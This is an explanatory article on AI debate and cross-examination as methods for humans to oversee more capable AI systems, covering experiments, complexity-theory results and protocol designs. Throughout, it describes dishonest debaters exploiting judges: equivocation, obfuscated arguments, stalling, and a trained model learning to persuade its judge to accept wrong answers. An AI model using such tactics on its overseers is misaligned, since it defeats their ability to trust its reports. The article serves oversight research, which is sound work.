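# Remote and restricted participation in AI debate and cross-examination

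## What is AI debate, and what can a restricted channel leave out?

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check for themselves. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides which wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed the method as a way of training AI systems, which learn from their wins and losses. Most of the debates that researchers have run since then use a restricted channel. The debaters write short texts, the judge often cannot open the source under debate, and in many set-ups the judge cannot ask the debaters anything. How much these limits matter depends on what they take away, and losses that have little in common are easily lumped together.

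Debate addresses a problem with the usual way of training AI assistants, in which people rate a system's outputs and training pushes the system towards whatever they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognise success at others they cannot do themselves, such as a robot's backflip, but some tasks are too hard for them to judge. OpenAI's web article *AI safety via debate* (2018) gives the examples of an AI working in a computer security environment and one coordinating a large set of industrial robots. If raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, their ratings train a model to sound truthful whether or not it is, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

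Debate is one method of scalable oversight, a term for methods that let a weaker supervisor supervise a more capable AI system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) discuss systems that may outperform humans on most of the skills a task requires.

### The 2018 game

The original game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
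2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge needs an instruction for step four, and Irving and colleagues suggest something like rewarding whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The method depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater who lies is easy to beat, and training should make both debaters honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test, and it may be true for some questions and judges and false for others. After training, the debate can stop after step two, and the user just gets the answer.

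"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, says Alaska. This answer is hard to judge on its own because there might be a better place. Bob says Bali, and the judge now leans towards him because Bali is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so the judge swings back to Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which puts Bali back in front. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it thinks would change the judge's mind.

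The judge could have felt quite sure after Bob's first turn, and again after Alice's reply, but each time the next statement added a missing fact that reversed the verdict. The debaters also left out a great deal, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's summer weather. They followed a single line of argument to its end. If Alice had dropped it at her second turn and said "Hawaii" instead, she should have lost, because Bali was already enough to beat Alaska. Statements can be short because the debate follows only one line, an idea the proposal supports with an analogy to complexity theory. This is also a little uncomfortable, because Bob could have made up the two weeks. Unless the judge can look it up, the only protection is that Alice wants to win and will say so if it's false.

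In the original game, neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters often assign one debater the wrong answer instead, to see whether the debater with the right answer wins.

For years, researchers mostly tested debate on models that hadn't been trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train models. One copy of a model solved a mathematics problem, another copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each side's score was its share of the votes, so a solver with six votes scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. When they trained the solver without a critic, it learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. With the critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer.

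### Consultancy, and who does what

Testing whether the second debater helps requires a comparison without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. A single consultant, either an AI or a person standing in for one, argues for one of two answers, and the judge questions the consultant before deciding. The experimenters assign the answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training from human ratings, where an unreliable expert talks to a person who cannot check the expert's claims.

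Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, their accuracy changed little, from 51.3% before to 48.8% after. Weaker AI judges got no comparable benefit from debate in most settings.

Consultancy may be too easy to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, because a real assistant does not argue for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also ran open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to defend. Their AI judges were about equally convinced whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one. This is a concern for everyday use, because Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*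 that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like consultancy.

That person is both judge and overseer, but in debate different parties can hold these roles. Debaters argue, the judge decides who won, and the overseer is responsible for supervising the AI system, whether or not they judge each debate. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short, so they proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most debates. In the mathematics experiment, the judge was a small, fixed model, and the researchers chose it and wrote the rules. Distinguishing the roles is useful because a limit on one may not apply to another. The experiment's rules hid the debaters' private reasoning from the judge and the opponent, but did not stop an overseer from reading it.

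### Four things a channel can restrict

A channel is everything one participant can send to another or see of them. Rules can narrow it by medium, amount, interaction or access.

Medium means text, voice or video. All four experiments in the table below used text, so they differ only in the other features. The one not yet mentioned, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), had AI debaters argue about short stories that the judges had not read.

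| Experiment | Amount | Interaction | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 750 characters a turn, at most 250 of them quotation | Judge comments and asks each round, and chooses when to stop | Judge cannot read the story; software certifies quotes |
| Khan and colleagues | Three rounds, 150 words per debater per round | Finished transcript, or questions between rounds | Judge cannot read the story; software checks quotes |
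| Carro and colleagues | Three turns each, 100 words a turn | Finished transcript | No special source for the debaters |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Critiques and rebuttals of 50, 100 or 150 words | Finished exchange | Judge sees problem and solution, not the private reasoning |

A rule can limit the amount of communication, measured in characters, words, turns or time, by capping it or penalizing its use. Michael and colleagues did both. Their judges earned a score of log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability they gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who ended at 80% on the correct answer after two extra rounds scored about −0.42, compared with −0.32 for the same confidence with no extra rounds. This gave judges a reason to stop once another round was unlikely to teach them much.

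Limiting how much debaters can write can also help sometimes. When the DeepMind team tried debate training without a word limit, the critic wrote longer texts and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The limit fixed that, but it also kept critics from explaining some points as fully as they needed to.

Interaction is about whether anyone can respond. In Khan and colleagues' plain version of debate, the judge read a transcript after the last round. In their interactive version, the judge could comment, ask for clarification or question either debater after every round, and both debaters saw what the judge wrote.

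Access covers the sources, the tools and the AI's written reasoning. A judge who cannot read a story may still get verified quotes from it, which software has matched against the text so that a debater cannot invent them. Hiding the story gives the debaters more knowledge than the judge, as a substitute for the greater ability that future systems may have over people. This substitute is convenient but imperfect, because an AI that reasons better than its judge poses a different difficulty from one that has only read more.

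### Remote is not the same as restricted

"Remote" refers to where the participants are, and "restricted" to what the rules stop them from exchanging. The two often go together, as when a witness gives evidence by telephone, but neither implies the other.

*Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) lists eight properties that a medium of conversation may have. Sharing a physical place is one of them, separate from seeing each other, hearing each other and receiving words as the other person produces them. On this list, a video call has everything that a face-to-face conversation has except the shared place, so it is remote but barely restricted. A conversation can also be restricted without being remote. OpenAI staff played a game in which two people described a picture of a cat or a dog to a judge who could not see it, and each could reveal just one pixel. The players and the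 judge could all sit at one table.

Letters lack almost all the properties of talk on Clark and Brennan's list, but the reader can reread them and the writer can revise them before sending, which talk doesn't allow. Being able to reread an argument is very useful to someone weighing it. None of the eight properties on the list concerns a word limit or a hidden document, so you can't tell everything a channel allows from its medium alone.

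*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a famous early case of deliberate restriction, the imitation game. An interrogator questions a human and a machine from another room and has to tell which is which. Turing wanted the answers typed, ideally by teleprinter, so that tone of voice could not help the interrogator. This restricted the medium but not the questions, which could be about anything from sonnets to chess. The interrogator could also still observe timing. In Turing's sample exchange, the answer to an addition problem comes after a pause of about 30 seconds.

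Typing hides a human debater's face and voice, but an AI normally works in text and has a voice only if developers add one. OpenAI's guide *Voice agents* describes how to add spoken conversation to an existing text workflow. ChatGPT's Standard voice mode, which OpenAI is retiring on 11 December 2026, writes out its answer before reading it aloud, according to Exame's *ChatGPT encerra modo de voz Avançado; GPT-Live vira padrão* (2026). Newer modes handle sound directly, so their speech is more than a reading of finished text, but the voice is still chosen. Meta's *Give Your Muse a Voice* (2026) offers users hundreds of voices for its assistant and an animated face they can show or hide, so the voice a listener hears reflects the setting the user picked.

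An AI debate is restricted when the rules stop a system from sending something it otherwise could, such as a longer argument, a reply to a question, the source document or the reasoning it wrote before answering. Being held in writing does not alone make a debate restricted.

### Losing evidence and losing cues

A restricted channel can deprive the judge of evidence about the question or of cues about the speaker. Such cues are features of how someone speaks, or of who is speaking, from which people infer honesty or competence. The human debates of Michael and colleagues include a clear example of each kind of loss.

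Their stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and in one round the two debaters together could quote at most about 1.8% of that. If neither quotes the passage that settles the question, the judge has to decide without that evidence. The researchers had also noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer to write, so they didn't show the judge either debater's latest speech until both had submitted. They also kept participants from learning who the others were until the debate was over. These rules removed cues without limiting what the judge could learn about the story. Clark and Brennan note that people read meaning into a delay in conversation but don't notice one in letters and email.

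A simple test is to imagine the same item on an unsigned card. A verified quote from the story would count for just as much, but the card couldn't convey a long pause before answering.

Removing voice or video mostly takes away cues, and limiting length or sources mostly takes away evidence. A ban on questions can take away both, because the judge misses the answer and the chance to see a debater dodge the question, which cross-examination is meant to expose.

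Judges also differ in how they use the same arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger AI debater and a weaker AI judge on coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score for sorting right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points. Those judges treated the critic's objections as claims to check against the problem. In the other two pairs, the critic brought no gain, and the judges checked much less after it responded, treating its disagreement as evidence in itself. Besides the small number of pairs, a limitation is that the critics in those two pairs were no better than their judges at spotting errors, so the lack of gain could be due to the judges' reduced checking or to critics with little to offer.

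Still, a judge can check a claim only if there is something to check it against. Irving and colleagues describe the limiting case, a debate over whether a coin landed heads or tails when nobody reveals the coin. One debater says heads, the other says tails, and the judge can base a decision only on the debaters themselves.

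## How can a judge decide correctly after seeing only fragments?

When there is something to check, a judge may need to check only a small part of it. In the board game Go, a beginner cannot tell whether a professional's opening move is good, because the answer depends on all the ways the game could continue. But a beginner can watch two strong players finish the game and then count the score. If White had a reply that refuted Black's opening, a strong White would have played it, so one finished game is evidence about a huge number of games that nobody played. Irving and colleagues base their argument for short debates on this comparison.

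An argument branches like a game, since each claim has possible objections and each objection has possible answers. The full reason for a conclusion is the whole tree, but the judge sees only one path through it, such as the one from Alaska to Bali to the passport. That path is informative because two opponents who both wanted to win chose it. But if Bob is weak and picks a feeble objection when a fatal one was available, the judge has no way to notice.

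When a debate follows only one path, refuting one of the opponent's arguments has to be enough to win, because otherwise the debaters would need to cover every branch. People may find this rule odd, since a team in competitive debating loses credit for leaving an opposing argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues suspect that judges will struggle with it. If Bob makes one moving point and one dull one, and Alice shows that the dull one was misleading, the judge may still side with Bob. The rule also works poorly when a case combines many weak pieces of evidence. For such cases, they propose that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater overstated it.

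### Halving the dispute

Counting prime numbers shows how few steps a debate can take. Suppose a judge must decide how many primes lie between 0 and 15. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. The judge can add, and can tell whether a single number is prime, but won't check all sixteen numbers. So Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until only one number remains, after four splits in total.

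| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's split | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

Alice has now committed herself to 15 being prime. The judge knows that 15 is 3 times 5, so Bob wins. The judge has checked four small sums and one number. Alice could choose where to put the extra prime, but she had to put it somewhere, because each pair of counts must add up to the total she gave before. If she had said six, she could have answered every challenge truthfully, and Bob could not have won.

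Doubling the range adds one challenge, so a range of about a million numbers takes 20. The same method works for any long calculation with fixed steps. Alice gives the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until a single step remains.

Checking a single step fails when the steps involve chance. In a simulation with random noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the outcome is very improbable. A judge who looks at one step will find nothing wrong with it, because the fault is in the pattern across steps. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

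### What the theorem assumes

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, and its categories can describe what debate adds. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. NP contains problems, such as large sudokus, whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE because a machine can go through the numbers one at a time and store only the running total. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns is another example.

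Irving and colleagues match these classes to ways of supervising an AI. A judge who has to answer alone can handle P, and one who checks an answer from a single AI can handle NP. Each round of debate after that extends the reach a little further, and if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE. In symbols, the answer to a question *q* is yes if

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1.

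Here *H* is the judge, who returns 1 if Alice has won. The formula describes a game in which Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge decides for her. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a fast judge with whom perfect play gives the right answer.

That judge is a program that makes no errors, and the debate's designer chooses it to suit the problem. The questions are exactly defined, unlike "Should we interview Eve?", and the debaters have unlimited computing power. For these reasons, Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

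The assumption about the debaters has caused the most trouble. In the table above, Bob could count the primes in each half himself. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the theorem requires Bob to be able to work out which of Alice's parts is wrong, and that finding the flawed part can be much harder than writing it. Alice can exploit this difficulty with an obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

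### Four pixels, six pixels

The language models of 2018 could not hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the image, which was hidden from the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single ink pixels, up to a total of four or six. The judge was a small neural network trained to guess digits from random ink pixels. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could query the judge while searching.

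| Ink pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

"Commitment" means that the liar names a false digit before anyone reveals a pixel and has to stick to it. Without commitment, the liar wins if the judge chooses any wrong digit. Suppose the image shows a 7. An uncommitted liar can begin with pixels that would also suit a 1, a 4 or a 9, see what the honest debater reveals, and steer the judge towards whichever wrong digit still fits. If the liar has committed to "1", the honest debater only has to show some ink from the bar across the top to rule it out.

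The jump from 48.2% to 85.2% overstates how much debate helped. The judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels, but between only two in the committed debate, where guessing would be right half the time. The liar had an advantage in that debate, though, because the researchers played each image once for each of the nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them worked. Debate without commitment is easier to compare with random pixels because the judge chose among all ten digits in both. It raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six.

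The lies that still worked after debaters had to commit to an answer mostly claimed an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was particularly easy. Nearly all the ink of a 5 falls where an 8 also has ink, so showing more of it doesn't help. One blank spot where an 8 should have ink would have exposed the lie, but the rules let debaters reveal only ink. The judge's problem in those games was probably less the number of pixels than the ban on showing blank ones.

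### One pixel and a conversation

In OpenAI's cat-or-dog game, the debaters could each reveal only one pixel, but they could also talk and draw rectangles on a blank canvas. Alice, who is honest, might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he says that the animal is a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of a certain thin rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit everything he has said, until they disagree about the colour of one pixel and Alice reveals it.

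Often neither player needs to reveal a pixel. If Alice states a pixel's colour and Bob doesn't reveal that pixel to challenge her, he effectively admits that she is right. The option to reveal one pixel can therefore support any number of statements, but only because the software shows the pixel's true colour. If Bob could change the colour, the judge would be no better off than with the coin that nobody reveals. Irving and colleagues report that the honest player usually won when they played the game informally, which is encouraging, though they did not formally measure it.

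Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model debates in which debaters can only reveal facts, not make claims about them. Each debater reveals *N* facts, and the judge updates correctly on every one. If the answer depends on *N* facts or fewer, the honest debater can reveal them all alone, and the judge reaches the right answer. If it depends on *N* + 1, the judge can end up as wrong as possible.

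They give three ways this can happen. Suppose the question is whether every part of a machine works, and every part does. The honest debater has to show each part, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. Or suppose the question is whether the number of faulty parts is odd or even. Any part the judge hasn't seen could flip the answer, and a judge who thinks faults are rare will feel sure after every turn and change sides at the next. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising alarming facts that the other side needs a turn or more to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience.

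These are worst cases. Debate does better when each fact is a separate, limited piece of evidence for or against, as with the pros and cons of a car. If the debaters lead with their strongest points, the judge can stop once the remaining points are too weak to change the result.

Letting the debaters make claims largely removes the difficulty with the machine. If Alice claims that every part works, Bob has to name one that doesn't. Inspecting that one part settles the dispute, however many parts the machine has. Kovařík and Carey consider commitments and high-level claims of this kind critical to whether debate succeeds.

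They also propose swapping the order of speaking to detect a debate that has gone wrong. If the swap changes the result much, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. In the four-pixel game without commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when the liar moved first. With commitment, the figures were 83.8% and 86.7%.

### Judges who lose the thread

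A debate can also be too long for its judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. This limit would not matter in Go, because a judge can check that each move is legal without remembering the earlier ones, and then count the final board. The PSPACE result also holds for such judges. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012) considers an even more limited judge, a program that reads the debate from beginning to end with a fixed amount of memory, however long the debate is. The program tosses coins to choose which part of a calculation to track. With a fixed number of tosses, it can check debates on every problem in P with an arbitrarily small chance of error.

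Irving and colleagues expect people, unlike programs of this sort, to make more mistakes when they see only fragments. They also worry about judges who can see a step but don't understand the words in it. In their example, Alice claims that the first mistake in a proof thousands of pages long is at Lemma 23.8. The debate narrows to one inference about "functors" and "adjoints", which the judge has never heard of. The judge may still be able to see that the conclusion follows from statements both sides accept. Alice can't switch to another lemma, because she said this was the *first* mistake. But a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical, and nobody knows how often people would fall for it.

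### A listener with time for two arguments

Economists studied judges with too little time well before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) describe a listener who has to choose between two outcomes. Five equally important facts bear on the choice, each supporting one outcome or the other, and the right outcome is the one that at least three of them support. Two debaters know all five facts. They can't lie, and each can raise only facts that support their own side. The listener has time for only two arguments in total. There are 32 possible combinations of the five facts, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of these lead the listener to the wrong outcome.

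| Who speaks | What wins | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One debater, two arguments | Any two facts | 10 |
| One debater, two arguments | Two facts from {1, 2, 3}, or both of {4, 5} | 4 |
| Both at once, one argument each | Best possible rule | 5 (an even chance of error in ten cases) |
| One argues, then the other answers | Best possible rule | 3 |

The ten mistakes are the cases in which the speaker has exactly two good facts and shows them both. Sorting the facts into two groups helps because a speaker with three good facts must have two in the same group. A speaker who deserves to win can therefore always win, and one who doesn't deserve to win does so in only four cases.

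Letting the other side answer brings the mistakes down to three, but only if the listener follows a strange rule. If the first debater raises fact 1, the second must answer with fact 2. The answer to fact 2 must be 3 or 5, the answer to 3 must be 4, the answer to 4 must be 2 or 5, and the answer to 5 must be 1 or 4. A debater who answers fact 1 with fact 4 loses, although fact 4 matters just as much as fact 2. The listener reasons that this debater would have used fact 2 if it had been available, so fact 2 must support the other side, even though nobody mentioned it.

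People seem to reason somewhat like this already. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in the world's capitals. Their opponent had cited a decline in Bangkok, and they could reply with an improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. Distance is irrelevant to the question, but a faraway example suggests that the debater couldn't find a closer one.

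In practice, the listener needs a rule that people can state and remember. The best rule based only on whether a city is in the Far East leads to seven mistakes, compared with as few as four with a single speaker. Adding an opponent can therefore make a hurried listener less accurate if the rule for weighing the answer is too crude.

Glazer and Rubinstein briefly mention a debate in which the listener never decides wrongly. The first debater lists three facts as favourable, and the opponent wins by showing that one of them is not. This design also relies on commitment, and the listener checks at most one fact.

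### How many human judgements does a debate need?

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) begins with the example of an AI that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but nobody can pay experts to read a whole contract for each training example.

In the basic doubly-efficient debate protocol, Alice writes out all her working, Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step and the lines it depends on. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the working is. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it also limits the work of the honest debater, who can beat a liar with unlimited computing power by doing little more work than solving the problem takes. The 2018 theorem left open the possibility that an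 honest debater could win only by trying every possible solution.

A second protocol allows for disagreement among human raters. Suppose an AI is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because its method has a clear flaw. She must also say how likely a person is to agree with her, for instance three in four. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. When a step involves chance, the protocol combines a random number from each debater so that Alice can't choose the result herself.

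This works as long as small errors in single judgements don't change the final answer much. An average over many people's answers meets this condition. Whether the number of yes answers is odd or even does not, because one changed answer flips the result. The number of judgements needed grows with the square of the final answer's sensitivity to such errors. It doesn't depend on the length of the working, but it can still be large. The formula in the published protocol gives millions of judgements on the disputed step even when the sensitivity is 1. Proofs like this seldom try to keep such numbers down, so a practical version might need far fewer. Alice also has to produce working that people could have checked in full, given enough time, and that limit is harder to get around.

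*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the "debate query complexity" of a question as the smallest number of bits, from the debate and the input combined, that a judge must read to be sure of deciding correctly. Its method breaks a calculation into *s* small operations, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one operation. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which is log₂ *s* bits long, then that operation's two input bits and one output bit, for a total of log₂ *s* + 3. This comes to 13 bits for a calculation with 1,024 operations and 43 bits for one with a trillion.

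The main theorem is that if debate with a fast judge can decide a question at all, the judge needs to read only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. When the answer depends on every bit of an input of length *n*, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give "around 20" as the practical figure for inputs of that size, though a long calculation will need more, as in the case of the trillion operations.

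Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues proved a similar result in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995). They showed that a judge who tosses coins can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a fixed number of bits of the debate. They counted only the bits read from the debate, whereas the 2026 figure also includes bits read from the input.

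Most of the 43 bits only specify where the judge should look, and the rest are for a single check that a person could make at a glance. The theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need as little reading.

Li and colleagues consider the case where Bob cannot tell which part of Alice's argument is false. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. If Alice says that 50 papers support the claim, a single bad one could overturn it, and Bob's chance of picking it falls to one in 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that her argument is too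 fragile, and if he is right, Alice loses immediately.

The debate then moves to the paper Bob picked, which Alice has to defend with further evidence, and continues this way until it reaches something a person can judge directly. After three such levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate 300 times would catch it about 99% of the time and take 300 human judgements. Checking everything at the bottom of a tree with 99 branches at each level would take 970,299 judgements.

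Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better for arguments of a given fragility if it can only ask people for judgements and can't examine how they reach them. Their rule makes true claims harder to defend when they hold only by a narrow margin. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, an honest Alice who argues from the majority also loses, and has to find a less fragile argument for the same conclusion.

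## How does cross-examination work when every answer is short text?

Narrowing a debate to a single claim works only if the claim keeps the same meaning throughout. In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI found that it often didn't. *Writeup* describes their debates, in which people stood in for AI systems. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, and the other defended a worse one. The puzzles were short but confusing, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

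In the early debates, people wrote free text, and the dishonest debater often evaded awkward questions by ignoring them, pretending not to understand them, or replying with a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Even smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on the question were unreliable.

So the team added structure. Each debater made an argument of a few claims, in at most 250 characters, and the opponent objected to particular claims. The next round addressed one of those objections, and whoever won the last round won the debate. This made it harder to wander off the subject, but 250 characters is only about 40 words, and a liar could exploit whatever didn't fit.

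Suppose an iceberg with a large air bubble in it floats in a full tub. Alice, who is lying, argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, so its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases and the tub overflows. The tub doesn't overflow, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, and losing some air hardly changes the iceberg's weight. The ice does push aside more water than before, but only because it now fills space below the waterline that the air used to fill.

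Alice's argument depends on "the iceberg's displacement" meaning two things. If Bob denies that the displacement increases, she can say she meant the ice alone, whose displacement does increase. If he denies that the water spills over, she can say she meant the ice and the air together, because an increase in that total would make the tub overflow. Bob can try to explain the switch, but the explanation is longer and harder to follow than the trick, and in practice it didn't reliably work. The judge also can't simply rule against anyone who writes something ambiguous, because at 250 characters the honest debater will too.

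### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy was to let Bob question Alice as she was before she knew where he would attack.

1. Bob picks something that Alice wrote earlier, such as a claim, an objection or a previous answer.
2. The system makes a copy of Alice in the state she was in just after writing it.
3. Bob asks the copy a question of at most 200 characters.
4. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
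5. Bob can show the judge this question and answer in place of an argument.

A debater can ask the same question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show. This happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the exchanges a debater quotes.

In the iceberg debate, Bob asks whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or just the ice. If the copy answers "just the ice", he argues that overflow no longer follows from displacement. If the copy answers "ice and air", he argues that the ice and air did not all sink lower, because the air escaped. If the copy won't answer, he can rephrase the question and then quote the evasion. A debater who refuses to say whether a claim is true will find it hard to rely on that claim later.

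For this to work, the copy must not know about the later debate. If it did, it could do what Alice can, which is to see which part of her argument is under attack and pick the meaning that protects it. The copies must not communicate with one another either, because the first one Bob questioned could tell the others which meaning to stick to. If Alice hasn't settled on a meaning from the start, her copies will eventually disagree, and Bob can show the judge both answers. If she has, her argument has a definite flaw that he can attack.

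This channel is restricted too, but the restriction applies to the debater's copies and gives the judge evidence. The judge also doesn't need to hear how an answer sounds. Two hundred characters are enough because Bob compares the answer with another one.

A language model is easy to isolate. In their work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one can run several copies of the model, or query the same model after deleting the earlier messages from its input. Under their formal definition, the judge can also question copies of both debaters and read only selected parts of the debate.

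Researchers also use "cross-examination" for simpler exchanges. In the model that *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) takes from that work, Alice states a probability for the next bit of a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or stops the debate and objects. The judge then checks that one claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their 2026 method "recursive cross-examination", and in it Bob points to one step of Alice's working. Bob asks no questions in either version, so neither deals with shifting meanings.

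### What does "between 5 and 10" mean?

Barnes and colleagues illustrate their rule with prime numbers. Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to her claim that five of them are no greater than 10, when only four are (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports this by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Before objecting, Bob asks a copy of Alice to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =.

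| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Does it contain two primes? | Can Alice add the two parts? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5, up to 10 | No, only 7 | Yes |
| From 5 up to 10 | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, she has counted 5 twice |

In the example, the copy chooses "more than 5, up to 10", so Bob objects to the claim that this range contains two primes. The judge only has to notice that 7 is the only one. If the copy had included 5, Bob would have objected that the two parts don't add up to five. Without the question, Alice could have waited to see which objection Bob made and then picked the other meaning.

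A single question resolves the ambiguity in this case. Ambiguity is a bigger problem when an idea takes more text to specify than the judge can read. Barnes and colleagues hoped, but were not certain, that questioning would help there too.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Their hope rests partly on a theoretical result. When Bob and Alice halve a dispute over a long calculation, they need to describe the computer's entire memory at the start, middle and end. This is why the original form of debate stops at PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory. If the memory is too big for the judge to read, Alice can only give a short description of it, and a huge number of memory contents may fit that description. Bob may know that no single version of the middle fits both halves of the calculation, but whichever half he challenges, Alice can choose a version that fits that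 half.

Cross-examination commits Alice to one version of the calculation's memory without anyone writing it out. Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for any single bit, such as the 5,000th bit of memory at the halfway point. If the copies answer consistently, their answers amount to a full record of the calculation, though almost none of it is ever read. Bob works out which half of the record contains an error, challenges that half, and repeats, which takes only 100 halvings for a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

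The last step involves only a few bits. If Alice states the bits that her copies would give, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If she changes one of them to make the step correct, Bob asks the copies for that bit several times and quotes an answer that contradicts her.

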